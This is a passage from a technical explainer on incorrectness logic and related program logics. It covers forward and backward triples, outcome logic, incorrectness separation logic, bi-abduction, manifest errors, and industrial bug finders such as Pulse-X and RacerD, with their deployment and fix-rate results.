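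Ascari and colleagues prove that five such rules are sound and complete, and that removing any of them makes the system incomplete. The best possible answer for a given error is pre(c)q, the set of all inputs that can lead to it. An analyser that cannot handle the whole set may drop disjuncts from the precondition. It then omits some dangerous inputs, but every input it lists can still trigger the error.

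Meta's security analysers Zoncolan, Mariana Trench and Pysa already worked in a similar way. For each function, they compute which inputs lead to a security error and pass this condition to the function's callers. They report an error when the condition reaches data that an attacker controls. Ascari and colleagues, one of whom works at Meta, write that these tools find more than half of the security bugs in Meta's family of apps. Ascari and colleagues present their logic as a justification after the fact, so the figure supports backward analysis in general more than their particular rules.

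### Going forward, then back

Backward analysis has its own difficulty with loops, because the analyser has to guess how many passes came before the error. *U-Turn* gives the example of a program that sets x to 10, counts down to 0 and then always fails. An analyser that goes back through only two passes concludes that x was 2 before the loop. The line x := 10 contradicts this, so the precondition becomes "false", which is a valid under-approximation but identifies no input. A forward analysis starts with x at 10 and runs until the loop ends.

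Pointers cause a similar problem. Two variables may hold the same memory address, in which case freeing one invalidates the other. A forward analysis processes the assignment that made them equal before it reaches the code that depends on it, while a backward analysis reaches that code first and has to consider both the case where they are equal and the case where they aren't.

Forward analysis can lose the cause of a failure. Naming the initial values sometimes prevents this. If X and Y stand for the initial x and y, the result for O'Hearn's program can include "X is even and Y is odd" even if later lines overwrite both variables. But it does not work for one program in *U-Turn*, which reads the value stored at an address and, if the value is 0, frees the address and fails. By then the memory cell that held the 0 no longer exists, so the result cannot describe its contents.

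*U-Turn* therefore combines the two analyses. The first pass builds a proof in incorrectness logic. The second works back from the error using sufficient incorrectness logic, following the same branches and the same number of loop iterations as the first proof.

In the paper's main example, one function builds a string of length l but omits the end marker when l is 3. The caller then sets l to 100 and calls another function, which measures the string by reading until it finds the marker. Without the marker, that function can read past the end of the allocated memory. The forward pass finds this error on the fourth iteration of the loop, but its triple gives only l = 100. The backward pass goes back through the four iterations, undoes the assignment to l, and finds that l was originally 3. A backward analysis alone would not have shown that exactly four iterations were needed.

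For any forward proof and any non-empty part of its result, the algorithm always finds a non-empty set of starting states within the original presumption. The final triple also holds in both directions, so every listed input can cause a listed error, and every listed error can come from a listed input. The algorithm requires a second pass over the code, and it may miss causes on paths that the forward proof did not explore.

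Running a backward pass and then a forward pass is useful when a program calls a library whose code is unavailable. A precondition describes the state before the call, so it cannot include what the library must return for the error to occur. The forward pass can add that requirement to the result.

### The objection from outcome logic

Zilberstein and colleagues trace the problem to the definition of the incorrectness triple. They distinguish reachability, meaning that some run ends in a given state, from under-approximation, meaning that a description may omit outcomes. O'Hearn's triple achieves both by requiring every state in the result to be reachable. Zilberstein and colleagues point out that a bug report needs only one reachable failing state.

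Their alternative, outcome logic, follows Hoare logic in requiring that running the program from any starting states that satisfy the precondition gives a result that satisfies the postcondition. But the postcondition now describes the set of final states as a whole. The assertion q₁ ⊕ q₂ holds if this set is the union of two non-empty parts, one satisfying q₁ and the other q₂.

Suppose a program requests memory and writes to it without checking whether the request succeeded. The Hoare postcondition "the write succeeds or the program crashes" is true even if the program never crashes. Replacing "or" with ⊕ requires both outcomes to occur. To ignore the successful runs, one can replace "the write succeeds" with ⊤, which holds of any set of outcomes. The postcondition "crash ⊕ ⊤" then means that at least one run crashes, which makes the triple equivalent to a backward triple.

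Outcome logic can also express failures that incorrectness logic cannot. Zilberstein and colleagues prove that a program can violate a list of desired outcomes in exactly three ways: a desired outcome never occurs, an undesired one sometimes does, or the program produces no outcome from some allowed starting state. An incorrectness triple can express only the second. For example, a correct shuffle can produce every permutation of its input and nothing else. Proving that a faulty shuffle can never return the cards in their original order requires an argument about every run, and an under-approximation may leave runs out.

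When a program is probabilistic, proving that it fails may also not tell you which inputs cause the failure. Suppose a program estimates an unknown threshold between 0 and 1. It draws 100 random points, checks which ones lie at or below the threshold, and returns the highest of those. The specification requires this estimate to be within 0.01 of the threshold at least 90% of the time. The estimate misses by more than 0.01 if no point lands in the last 0.01 below the threshold. This happens with probability 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%, which exceeds the 10% allowed, so the program violates its specification.

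Outcome logic can prove this with the postcondition "the error exceeds 0.01 with probability at least 0.99¹⁰⁰". A probabilistic incorrectness triple with the same postcondition would be false, because the program would have to be able to produce every probability distribution that satisfies it, including one in which the error is always large. To make the triple true, the postcondition would have to give the probability of each possible guess. Zilberstein and colleagues conclude that probabilistic versions of incorrectness logic are not a promising line of research.

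Ascari and colleagues found a two-branch program whose full set of dangerous inputs they could not derive in the 2023 version of outcome logic, although each half was easy to prove. Zilberstein's 2024 revision added a rule for such cases and made the system complete.

### What forward triples do better

The main argument for forward triples concerns discarding paths. Suppose a program frees the memory at x if b is true, then writes to x either way. It crashes only when b is true. A forward analyser reaches the end with two disjuncts, one for the crash and one for the successful write. In incorrectness logic, the analyser can delete the second disjunct and keep "crash and b is true" without changing the presumption.

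A backward triple doesn't allow the analyser to delete a disjunct from the postcondition, because that strengthens the postcondition. The analyser would first have to add "b is true" to the precondition. Outcome logic has the same restriction when a branch depends on a condition, though it can drop branches that the program chooses arbitrarily. Zilberstein and colleagues reply that both approaches have to record b somewhere, and that the precondition is the more useful place. They expected outcome logic to scale to large codebases, but acknowledged in 2023 that nobody had yet demonstrated this.

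In practice, forward tools often move such conditions into the presumption. Zilberstein and colleagues note that Pulse-X, an analyser based on incorrectness logic, does this to produce more useful reports. *U-Turn* reports that the developers of UNTer, a logic for proving that programs can run forever, made a similar discovery when they implemented it. Pulse was already computing triples that hold in both directions, although nobody had designed it to do so.

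This makes the objection less pressing for people who use these tools. It doesn't refute it, because the guarantee about inputs comes from how Pulse constructs its triples, and the definition of an incorrectness triple doesn't require it. The shuffling and probability examples also show limits of the logic, but they matter little to a tool that looks only for crashes.

### Bounding the outcomes from both sides

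Some logics prove the presence and the absence of failures with a single triple. Roberto Bruni, Roberto Giacobazzi, Roberta Gori and Francesco Ranzato introduced local completeness logic in 2021. It keeps the incorrectness triple but restricts the rule of consequence, so one can always recover an over-approximation from the result.

Suppose the over-approximations are intervals, and a program can end with x at 0, 2, 4, 6, 8 or 10. The result "x is 0 or 10" is an under-approximation, and the smallest interval around it, from 0 to 10, contains every possible outcome. The logic therefore allows a proof to drop the four middle values but not 10, because without 10 the interval would miss a reachable state.

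The result "x is 0 or 10" is then enough to decide any claim that x stays within some interval. It proves that x never exceeds 10, and it refutes the claim that x never exceeds 8, because x can reach 10. It doesn't show whether x is ever 5, because 5 is between 0 and 10 but not in the result.

Exact separation logic, by Petar Maksimović and colleagues, requires the result to equal post(c)p. Such a triple is both a Hoare triple and an incorrectness triple, so an analyser can use the same stored summary of a function to verify some callers and find bugs in others. But a proof cannot add states to simplify a description or delete states to save time. Zilberstein and colleagues doubt that either of these logics can support practical tools, because verifiers rely on adding states and bug finders on deleting them.

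### Failures that no single run shows

All the triples so far describe failures that a single run can exhibit, or outcomes that are missing from a set of runs. An information leak is different, because it depends on how the output changes with a secret. Take this program:

`if secret is even then out := 0 else out := 1`

Neither output is wrong by itself, but comparing a run where the secret is 2 with one where it is 3 reveals the leak.

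In 2020, Toby Murray published an under-approximate logic for pairs of runs and used it to prove that small example programs were insecure. Its triples require every pair of final states in the result to come from some pair of starting states in the presumption. Here, the starting states differ only in the secret, and one final state has output 0 while the other has output 1.

Two differing runs prove a leak only if the program is deterministic. A program that ignores the secret and arbitrarily sets `out` to 0 or 1 can produce 0 in one run and 1 in the other, but it leaks nothing. To prove a leak in a nondeterministic program, one can show that some output is possible with one secret and impossible with another. A logic that only under-approximates cannot prove that the output is impossible, because that claim covers every run with the other secret.

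Thibault Dardinier and Peter Müller's Hyper Hoare Logic (2023) handles such claims with assertions about whole sets of states. It can both prove and disprove hyperproperties, which relate several runs of a program. According to Zilberstein and colleagues, it has the same semantics as the version of outcome logic that works with sets of final states.

### How the logics fit together

Hoare triples put an upper bound on post(c)p, and incorrectness triples put a lower bound on it. Backward triples put a lower bound on pre(c)q, the set of inputs that can lead to q. A fourth kind of triple puts an upper bound on this set, pre(c)q ⊆ p, so every input from which c can reach q lies in p. Patrick Cousot and colleagues introduced such triples as necessary preconditions. If q describes an error, no input outside p can lead to it. For O'Hearn's program and the error z = 42, p has to include every state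 where z is already 42 or where x is even and y is odd.

A 2022 classification by Zhang and Kaminski treats this condition as partial incorrectness. Partial correctness tolerates runs that never end, and partial incorrectness tolerates results that never occur. If no input can reach q, the condition holds for every p, so a triple in partial incorrectness logic does not prove that a bug exists. (The "partial" reading that Brotherston and colleagues study is different, since it tolerates runs that never end.)

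Ascari and colleagues prove that a necessary-precondition triple is equivalent to the Hoare triple {not p} c {not q}. If no input outside p can reach q, every run from outside p that ends must end outside q. They also show that negating both conditions does not turn an incorrectness triple into a backward one. For x := 1, both kinds of triple hold with "x ≥ 0" before and "x = 1" after, but neither holds when the conditions are negated, because the program always ends with x = 1.

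| Logic | Direction | Approximation | Main use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hoare logic | forward | over | proving that failures are absent |
| Incorrectness logic | forward | under | proving that the program can reach certain failures |
| Sufficient incorrectness logic | backward | under | finding inputs that can cause a failure |
| Necessary preconditions, or partial incorrectness | backward | over | ruling out inputs as causes |
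| U-Turn | forward, then backward | under | finding a failure and then its causes |
| Outcome logic | from every start to a set of outcomes | over or under | correctness, bugs, missing outcomes and probabilities |
| Local completeness logic | forward | under, with an over-approximation recoverable | proving or refuting claims in a chosen vocabulary |
| Exact separation logic | forward | exact | summaries for both verification and bug finding |
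| Murray's relational logic | forward, on pairs of runs | under | proving that information leaks |
| Hyper Hoare Logic | forward, on sets of runs | over or under | proving and disproving claims that compare runs |

*Systematic Design of Separation Logics* (Bruni, Gazzella and Gori, 2026) aims to derive such systems from common principles. It sorts the four basic logics by direction and approximation, and matches each with its separation logic, a version for programs that manipulate memory. Bruni and colleagues give a method for deriving the rules for individual memory commands from what those commands mean, and use it to build a separation logic for necessary preconditions, which had none. They reuse existing rules for loops and branches. In most of the cases they examined, the derived systems could prove triples that the earlier, hand-designed ones could not.

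Baldan, Bruni and colleagues (2026), in *The Program Logic of Abstract Interpretation*, propose a single logic, APPL, that includes Hoare logic, incorrectness logic and logics for comparing runs. Abstract interpretation analyses programs using a limited set of properties, such as signs or intervals, which can make the ordinary disjunction rule unsound.

For example, squaring a negative number gives a positive one, and so does squaring a positive number. If the vocabulary has no word for "non-zero", the narrowest description that covers both kinds of input is "any integer". The disjunction rule would then prove that every square is positive, which is false for 0. APPL allows a proof to combine cases only under a condition that excludes such gaps. Baldan and colleagues found they needed the same restricted rule to make the logic complete for properties that compare runs. They obtain incorrectness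 logic by reversing the ordering of the assertions, so a proof may move to a smaller set of outcomes where Hoare logic would move to a larger one.

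## How can one procedure be analysed without the rest of the program?

Le, Raad and colleagues (2022) explain in *Finding Real Bugs in Big Programs with Incorrectness Logic* that a tool can take part in Facebook's code reviews only if it finishes within minutes, which is too little time to analyse the whole program. Sometimes no whole program exists. A library, for example, is a collection of procedures (named pieces of code that other code can call), and nobody may have written the programs that will use it yet. Even in a complete C program, a symbolic executor that starts at main(), the procedure where the program begins, may never reach many of the other procedures.

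An analyser can instead examine each procedure separately, store the resulting triples as its summary, and use the summary at every call. Godefroid's summaries from 2007 worked this way, but he used them to speed up an analysis of the whole program. Microsoft added similar summaries to SAGE, though most deployments leave them off because other techniques handle the number of paths better. Le and colleagues wanted summaries that would let an analysis begin anywhere in the code. Their analyser, Pulse-X, uses the same method as Infer, a tool that Facebook, Amazon and Microsoft use, but bases it on a different logic.

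### Describing part of memory

A summary has to hold wherever other code calls the procedure. In languages such as C, this is difficult because of pointers, which are variables that hold memory addresses. If two pointers hold the same address, a write through one changes what the program reads through the other. A pointer may also be null, meaning that it points nowhere, and a program that reads or writes through a null pointer normally crashes. Hoare, who introduced null in 1965, later called it "my billion-dollar mistake", as Le recounts.

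O'Hearn, John Reynolds and others developed separation logic, an extension of Hoare logic, to reason about pointers. The assertion x ↦ 3 (read "x points to 3") describes a memory with exactly one cell, at the address in x, containing 3. The assertion x ↦ _ allows that cell to contain any value, and emp describes a memory with no cells. The separating conjunction p * q (read "p and separately q") means that memory splits into two parts that do not overlap, one satisfying p and the other q.

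*Incorrectness Logic for Scalable Bug Detection* (Raad, 2023) shows how separation logic avoids having to list which addresses differ. The command `[x] := 1` writes 1 to the cell at address `x`. After `[x] := 1; [y] := 2; [z] := 3`, the three cells hold 1, 2 and 3 only if the addresses differ, so an ordinary precondition has to include `x ≠ y`, `x ≠ z` and `y ≠ z`. Ten pointers would need 45 such inequalities. In separation logic, the precondition `x ↦ _ * y ↦ _ * z ↦ _` implies all three inequalities, because `*` requires the cells to be in separate parts of memory.

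The frame rule makes local reasoning possible. It lets us infer {p * r} c {q * r} from {p} c {q}, provided that c does not assign to any variable in r. For example, {x ↦ 5} `[x] := 1` {x ↦ 1} extends to {x ↦ 5 * y ↦ 2} `[x] := 1` {x ↦ 1 * y ↦ 2}. A summary therefore needs to mention only the cells that the procedure uses, and the frame rule adds the caller's other cells.

### Why freeing memory breaks the frame rule

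A bug finder needs the same rule for incorrectness triples. *Local Reasoning About the Presence of Bugs* (Raad, Berdine and colleagues, 2020) describes a problem with simply combining separation logic and incorrectness logic. The problem comes from `free(x)`, which returns the cell at x to the system so that the program can no longer use it. Suppose the cell holds 1 beforehand. Separation logic treats the cell as gone afterwards, so the postcondition is emp.

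| Step | Triple | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | [x ↦ 1] `free(x)` [ok: emp] | the cell disappears |
| 2 | [x ↦ 1 * x ↦ 1] `free(x)` [ok: emp * x ↦ 1] | frame rule, adding x ↦ 1 |
| 3 | [false] `free(x)` [ok: x ↦ 1] | simplifying both sides |

In step 2, the presumption puts the same cell in two separate parts of memory, so no state satisfies it. But the result describes ordinary states in which the cell at x still exists and holds 1. The final triple therefore means that `free(x)` can leave the cell in use, starting from no state at all. An analyser that relied on this could report a failure that never happens. (Raad and colleagues add to the first result that x holds an address, but this does not prevent the problem.) The same steps are harmless in Hoare logic, where an impossible precondition makes any triple true.

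The mistake arises because emp keeps no record that `free(x)` used the cell, so the frame rule can add the cell back afterwards. Raad and colleagues repair this in incorrectness separation logic with a new assertion, written here as x ↛, which means that x holds the address of a freed cell. This assertion takes up the cell's place in memory, just as x ↦ 1 does, so x ↛ * x ↦ 1 is impossible. The rule for freeing becomes

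[x ↦ 1] `free(x)` [ok: x ↛]

If we add x ↦ 1 to both sides again, the presumption is still impossible, but now the result is too, so the triple simplifies to [false] `free(x)` [ok: false]. This triple is trivially true because its result contains no states for the program to reach.

The new assertion also lets the logic describe two common memory errors. Freeing a cell twice gives [x ↛] `free(x)` [er: x ↛], and writing to a freed cell gives [x ↛] `[x] := 1` [er: x ↛]. Without x ↛, an analyser could not distinguish a freed address from one it has no information about. Infer already kept informal records of freed addresses to report these errors.

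Freed cells leave a record, so the number of cells in a description never shrinks, which preserves information that ordinary separation logic loses. Bruni and Gori give the example of a program that allocates a new cell, stores its address in x and then frees it, while y points to an existing cell. At the end, x and y must differ. Separation logic cannot derive this from the rules for the two commands, because once the freed cell disappears from the description, nothing there distinguishes x from y. In the repaired logic, the result y ↦ _ * x ↛ implies that they differ. Raad and colleagues prove a general version, the footprint theorem, which states that a command's effect on the whole memory follows from its effect on the cells it accesses.

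Ordinary separation logic also requires that the program cannot fail from any state in the precondition. As *Outcome Separation Logic* (2023) points out, this requirement does not suit a logic about failures. Separation logic needs it because of programs such as `[x] := 1`, which fails in an empty memory, so no run ends normally. Under Hoare's original definition, {emp} `[x] := 1` {emp} would then be true, and adding x ↦ 17 to both sides would prove that writing 1 to the cell leaves it at 17. Incorrectness separation logic can do without the requirement, because [emp] `[x] := 1` [ok: emp] is already false when no run ends normally and the program cannot reach the state the result describes.

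Raad and colleagues proved that their rules are sound but left completeness open. Lee and Nakazawa later proved relative completeness by computing every state a program can reach, with separate cases wherever two pointers might hold the same address. *Concurrent Incorrectness Separation Logic*, by Raad, Berdine and colleagues, extends the logic to concurrent programs.

### Inferring what a procedure needs

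Applying the frame rule requires a presumption, but programmers rarely write these down. An analyser can infer them using a technique called bi-abduction. Abduction means reasoning from a conclusion to a missing premise, and the "bi" means that the analyser has to find two unknowns at once.

Suppose an analyser has reached the state y ↦ 2 * z ↦ 3, and the next command is `[x] := 1`. The command needs a cell at x, which the current description does not include. The missing part is x ↦ V, where V stands for the unknown contents, and the untouched remainder, or frame, is y ↦ 2 * z ↦ 3. The analyser adds the missing part to the whole procedure's presumption and keeps the frame unchanged, which gives the new state x ↦ 1 * y ↦ 2 * z ↦ 3. A procedure call works the same way, with the called procedure's summary in place of the rule for a single command.

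Let A be the current state, P the presumption of the summary, M the missing part and F the frame. A verifier needs M and F such that A * M implies P * F. A bug finder needs P * F to imply A * M, because its rule of consequence runs the other way. For example, suppose the current state is x ↦ _, and a summary applies only when the cell holds 7. A bug finder can use this summary because it may consider only the reachable states in which the cell holds 7, but a verifier cannot, because the cell might hold something else. If the current state is x ↦ 7 and the summary starts from x ↦ _, a verifier can use the summary but a bug finder cannot, because the results in the summary may all come from cells that held other values.

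Cristiano Calcagno, O'Hearn and colleagues introduced bi-abduction for verification in 2009. According to Le, it analysed about 2.5 million lines of the Linux kernel in under 30 minutes, and the work led to Infer. In a later version of bi-abduction, described in *Compositional Symbolic Execution for the Next 700 Memory Models (Extended Version)* (2025), the analyser starts with an empty presumption and runs the code symbolically. When a step fails because something is missing from memory, the analyser adds it to both the current state and the presumption, then continues.

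A bad guess about what is missing can make the analyser miss a bug, but it does not cause a false alarm. *Compositional Symbolic Execution à la Carte (Extended Version)* (2026) explains that either the run cannot continue and produces no triple, or the analyser produces a useless triple equivalent to [false] c [false].

Bi-abduction is simpler for finding bugs than for verification. Suppose one branch of a procedure writes to the cell at x and the other writes to the cell at y. Following the first branch produces the precondition x ↦ _, but this does not make the second branch safe. A verifier therefore has to analyse the procedure again from each precondition and discard those that fail on some branch. A bug finder can keep the triple for each branch without rechecking it, because a triple about one branch is also true of the whole procedure.

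Loops are also simpler to analyse. A verifier has to guess an invariant, and for a loop over a linked list, the invariant has to describe lists of any length. Pulse-X limits both the number of times it unrolls each loop and the number of disjuncts, so it needs only assertions about individual cells. Le and colleagues deliberately kept this part of the design simple, and they report better results than they had expected.

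### Two procedures and a null pointer

Le and colleagues illustrate the whole process with two short procedures. In the first, `z := [y]` reads the cell at address y and stores its contents in z.

```
set(y, v):
    z := [y]
    [z] := v

foo():
    x := malloc(); assume(x != null)
    [x] := null
    set(x, 1)
```

Since foo calls set, Pulse-X summarises set first. At the start, Pulse-X assumes nothing about memory except that the two parameters exist. The first line of set reads the cell at y, so there are three cases. If y is null or the address of a freed cell, the line fails. Otherwise, bi-abduction adds y ↦ W to the presumption, where W stands for the cell's unknown contents, and z receives W.

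The second line writes to address W, which again gives three cases because W may be null, the address of a freed cell, or the address of a cell in use. The summary therefore contains five triples.

| Presumption of set(y, v) | Exit | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| y = null | er | the first line reads through null |
| y ↛ | er | the first line reads a freed cell |
| y ↦ null | er | the second line writes through null |
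| y ↦ W * W ↛ | er | the second line writes to a freed cell |
| y ↦ W * W ↦ U | ok | the cell at W now holds v |

(These are simplified. Pulse-X also has cells for the variables themselves, which the table leaves out.)

Pulse-X then analyses foo, starting from emp. `malloc()` allocates a new cell or returns null if it fails, and `assume` keeps only the runs in which the allocation succeeds. The next line stores null in the new cell, giving the state x ↦ null.

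At the call to set(x, 1), the analyser compares this state with the five presumptions, replacing y with x. The presumption x ↦ null matches exactly, so nothing is missing. The others contradict the state. For instance, the first requires x to be null, but x holds the address of a cell in use. The last requires the cell at x to contain the address of another cell, but it contains null.

The call therefore fails, leaving x ↦ null. Because x exists only inside foo, the analyser gives its address a neutral name, L, and obtains the final error triple:

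[emp] foo() [er: there is an L such that L ↦ null and L ≠ null]

The empty presumption means that foo does not require its caller's memory to contain anything. Pulse-X found the error without reanalysing the code of set, and it can reuse the five triples for every other procedure that calls set.

### When is a true triple worth reporting?

Four of the five triples for set describe errors, and all four are true. Reporting them would still annoy programmers, as an even simpler procedure shows. In C, `*x = 10` writes 10 to the cell at x:

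`deref(x) { *x = 10; }`

Pulse-X infers [x = null] deref(x) [er: x = null], which means that the procedure fails if a caller passes it null. But many procedures rely on an unwritten rule that callers will pass a valid address, so perhaps no caller ever passes null. Raad imagines a developer replying to the report with "But I never call foo with null!"

Infer had this problem too. Its logic was designed to prove that bugs are absent, so when a proof failed, Infer used heuristics to decide whether to report a bug. Its developers adjusted the heuristics in response to feedback, but no theory explained when they would work. Le and colleagues replace the heuristics with a definition. An error triple [p] c [er: q] is manifest if, for every starting state s, c has a run from s that fails in some state satisfying q * true. (The "* true" allows for other cells in the caller's memory.) Any other error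 triple is latent.

The error in deref is latent, because the procedure works correctly whenever x is a valid address. Pulse-X keeps the triple in the summary but does not report the error. If another procedure always calls deref with null, Pulse-X can use the triple to prove a manifest error in the caller. In the longer example, a latent error in set became a manifest error in foo in the same way.

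A bug is manifest if, from every starting state, some run of the procedure fails. For example, a procedure that requests memory and uses it without checking for null has a manifest bug, because the request could fail on any call, even though it usually succeeds. Le's lecture slides describe a manifest bug as one that any call will trigger, which is too strong.

This definition starts from the inputs, so it is closer to a backward triple than to an incorrectness triple. Le and colleagues call the connection curious. Zilberstein and colleagues see it as evidence for their own approach, since a single outcome-logic triple with the precondition "true" can express that an error is manifest, which is much harder to express in incorrectness logic. Pulse-X establishes the guarantee about inputs with an extra test, which it applies to each error triple after proving it.

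The test is necessary because an analyser cannot check every possible starting state one by one. Le and colleagues prove that an error triple is manifest if it meets four conditions:

1. The presumption is emp, with no conditions on any values.
2. At least one state satisfies the result.
3. The result does not fix the address of any cell it mentions, so it may say "there is an L such that L ↦ null" but may not name a particular address.
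4. The other conditions in the result can still be satisfied whatever addresses the cells have and whatever values the procedure started with.

The final triple for foo passes because its presumption is emp, its result is possible, and L can be any address, since addresses are never null. The triple for deref fails the first condition because its presumption is x = null. In practice, Pulse-X relaxes this condition slightly and allows presumptions that require parameters and global variables to exist but do not restrict their contents.

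The last two conditions are necessary because the cause of a failure can appear in a forward triple's result instead of its presumption. For example, for `if x = 7 then error()`, where X is the initial value of x, Pulse-X can prove a triple that places no condition on X in the presumption but has X = 7 in the result. The error occurs only for that one input, and the triple fails the fourth condition because X = 7 is false for every other value of X.

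A stranger example is `z := malloc(); if z = x then error()`. The program fails only if the new cell has the address stored in x, which is impossible if a cell at that address is already in use. A triple can express that the two addresses are equal by using the same name for both, which violates the third condition. Or it can name the new address Y and add Y = X, which satisfies the third condition but violates the fourth.

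The four conditions are sufficient but not necessary, so some manifest errors fail the test. Le and colleagues found the strict version too cautious for code such as `free(x); [x] := 2`. If x points to a cell in use, the first command frees it and the second fails. If the program has already freed the cell, the first command fails. The code fails either way, but the triple for the first case has the presumption x ↦ _ rather than the emp that the strict test requires. A relaxed version of the test therefore allows the presumption to require cells in use, but not freed ones.

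A program leaks memory if it loses track of a cell without freeing it. The 2020 logic could not express this, so Le and colleagues added a special cell that records every address the program has requested and not yet freed. At the end of each procedure, the analyser checks whether the program can still reach all of these addresses by following pointers from its global variables. Pulse-X reports latent leaks as well as manifest ones, because a leak is rarely the caller's fault, even if some callers avoid it. It also reports latent null-pointer errors in main(), because main() has no caller within the program that could avoid them.

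### From a manifest error to a failing program

A manifest error in one procedure does not by itself show that the whole program can fail. Le and colleagues connect the two with a theorem that they call the true-positives property. It applies to complete programs, meaning those that have a main() procedure and define every procedure they call:

*If a procedure f() in a complete program has a manifest error, then either f() is dead code, which means that it is not reachable from main(), or main() has a run that ends in an error.*

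The proof follows almost directly from the definition. If f() is reachable, some run of main() reaches a call to f() in some state s. Because the error is manifest, f() has a failing run from every state, including s. Joining the two runs gives a run of main() that ends in the error. Because the definition covers every starting state, the argument holds whichever s the program produces.

A procedure is "reachable" if some run of the program actually calls it. If the only call to f() is guarded by a condition that is never true, f() is dead code even though its name appears in the program. No analyser can recognise every such case, for the same reason that no algorithm can determine for every program whether it stops. A report about dead code is a false alarm for the complete program, but the procedure will still fail if someone later calls it. For a library, whose callers may not exist yet,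 knowing about that failure is often more useful than knowing whether any current code reaches it.

The theorem covers only manifest errors. Pulse-X also reports latent leaks and errors that pass only the relaxed test, and the argument for reporting these depends on judgements about what developers want to fix.

The theorem also describes a simplified model of programs, which Pulse-X does not follow exactly. When Pulse-X reaches a call whose code it cannot see, it assumes that the call gives arbitrary values to its result and any pointer arguments, and leaves the rest of memory unchanged. It also treats numbers as fractions of unlimited precision, although computers use integers of limited size. For example, the equation 2x = 1 has the solution ½, so Pulse-X could follow a branch that no integer x can take. Le and colleagues encountered false alarms in practice, and attribute all of them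 to calls into unknown code.

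## Do the tools built on it find bugs that developers fix?

Maintainers of OpenSSL, a widely used cryptography library, fixed 15 new bugs that Pulse-X found. An older tool, RacerD, led to more than 2,500 fixes at Facebook before O'Hearn published incorrectness logic. Both counts come from the people who built the tools, and they count fixes because it can be hard to tell whether a report is correct. Blackshear, Gorogiannis and colleagues (2018) write in *RacerD* that programmers and reviewers at Facebook sometimes could not tell whether a report was a false alarm, even after hours of inspection. They consider the false alarm rate unmeasurable in a large deployment and instead track the fix rate, the share of reports that developers fix.

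### Why companies accept missed bugs

A tool's accuracy alone may not get bugs fixed. When Facebook first tried Infer in 2014, it ran the analysis in batches on code that had already been merged, and developers fixed almost none of the reported bugs. The company then ran the same analysis on each proposed change and posted the results during code review. According to O'Hearn (2023), in *Underapproximate Reasoning at Scale*, the fix rate rose to about 70%. Blackshear and colleagues explain that reports during review reach developers while they are already thinking about the code, so they don't have to interrupt other work.

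Google had a similar experience with FindBugs, a tool that looks for suspicious patterns in Java code. *Lessons from Building Static Analysis Tools at Google* (Sadowski, Aftandilian and colleagues, 2018) describes three failed attempts to introduce it. In 2006, a team posted nightly results on a dashboard, which few engineers visited. In May 2009, hundreds of engineers spent a week reviewing 3,954 warnings. They filed bug reports for 44% of them but fixed only 16% of them. Many of the warnings described actual bugs that were not worth fixing. The team then posted warnings during code review, as Facebook later did, but this also failed, partly because false alarms made developers lose confidence in the tool.

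Google now judges its tools by what it calls effective false positives, meaning reports that lead to no positive action by the developer. These include correct reports that nobody understands, but not mistaken ones that prompt someone to make the code clearer. Checks that stop code from compiling must produce none, and for checks that appear in code review, they may make up at most 10% of reports. Sadowski and colleagues admit that the 10% limit was initially somewhat arbitrary, but say that it suits developers and matches the limit at other companies.

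These rules limit false alarms but not missed bugs. A false alarm wastes developers' time and makes them less likely to read the next report, while a missed bug leaves them no worse off than having no tool. Google met its limits mostly with simple checks that analyze one procedure at a time. Facebook also wanted to find bugs that span several procedures. Blackshear and colleagues cite a survey in which 65% of the races Infer reported required looking at more than one procedure or file.

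### RacerD gives up on proof

A data race occurs when two threads, parts of a program that run at the same time, access the same memory without coordination and at least one writes to it. For example, if two threads both read a counter at 5 and add 1, both may store 6, losing one of the additions. Programmers usually prevent this with a lock, which only one thread can hold at a time.

In early 2016, a team at Facebook began work on a tool to prove that Java programs have no data races, and expected a proof of concept to take about two years. Late that year, engineers who were converting part of the Android app's News Feed to use several threads heard about the project. They couldn't wait for proofs, and asked for a tool that would find many real races quickly. It had to report within 15 minutes on changes to a codebase of millions of lines, and it could not require programmers to write down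 which lock protects which data.

The resulting tool, RacerD, summarises each method (a procedure belonging to a class of objects) by listing the memory it accesses, whether it holds a lock at the time, and whether it runs on the app's main thread. RacerD then compares the summaries in pairs. Suppose the main thread writes a counter while holding a lock and reads it without one, and other threads only read it while holding the lock. No race is possible, because the main thread cannot read and write at the same time. If a programmer adds a method in which another thread writes the counter, RacerD reports a race between that write and the main thread's unlocked read, even if the new method holds the lock.

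RacerD doesn't check the different orders in which two threads' instructions might run. Blackshear and colleagues calculate that for two threads with 40 instructions each, checking every order at a billion per second would take more than 3.4 million years. RacerD also compares memory accesses by name, so it can miss a race between accesses that use different names for the same object.

During the News Feed conversion, developers resolved more than 2,500 of RacerD's reports. Hundreds of the fixes changed how the code behaves, and hundreds of others only added annotations to document which thread runs it, so the total is larger than the number of races removed. One of the Android engineers said the conversion would not have been tenable without the tool.

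Developers fixed 50% of RacerD's reports within the same code change. To estimate how many of the rest were false alarms, Blackshear and colleagues looked at another Facebook tool, which finds values that a program stores and never uses. In theory that tool raises no false alarms, but developers fixed only 70% of its reports, since they may leave a fix for later or find that the faulty code belongs to another team. If 30% of RacerD's reports also go unfixed for such reasons, about 20% are false alarms. Blackshear and colleagues call the estimate speculative, but samples of the ignored reports gave them a similar impression.

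RacerD was known to have missed only three races that reached users during the conversion, all because of programming mistakes in its own code. There may have been others that nobody noticed.

Blackshear and colleagues also compared RacerD with Chord, a race detector designed to catch every race except those that involve certain language features. On all eight test programs, RacerD raised less than a third as many alarms. The researchers checked by hand the reports on one of these programs, a tool for downloading web pages. Chord raised 30 alarms, of which 6 were real. RacerD raised 9, all real, 3 of which Chord had missed.

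### A theorem for a tool already in use

RacerD's designers had not proved anything about it. It could miss races, so the usual theorem for verifiers did not apply, and it could also raise false alarms. To miss fewer races, Facebook's engineers tried tracking when different names refer to the same object and, separately, tracking objects that become visible outside the method that created them. Each change caused too many false alarms to go into production.

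Gorogiannis, O'Hearn and Sergey (2018), in *A True Positives Theorem for a Static Race Detector*, therefore looked for conditions under which such a tool raises no false alarms at all. Their theorem concerns an idealised language with these restrictions:

- There is one class of objects, and programs never destroy an object.
- Exactly two threads run, and they share a single lock. Each block of code that takes the lock also releases it.
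- There are no global variables, and local variables receive a value before their first use.
- No method calls itself, directly or through other methods.
- Either branch of an `if` can always run, and a loop can stop or continue after any pass.

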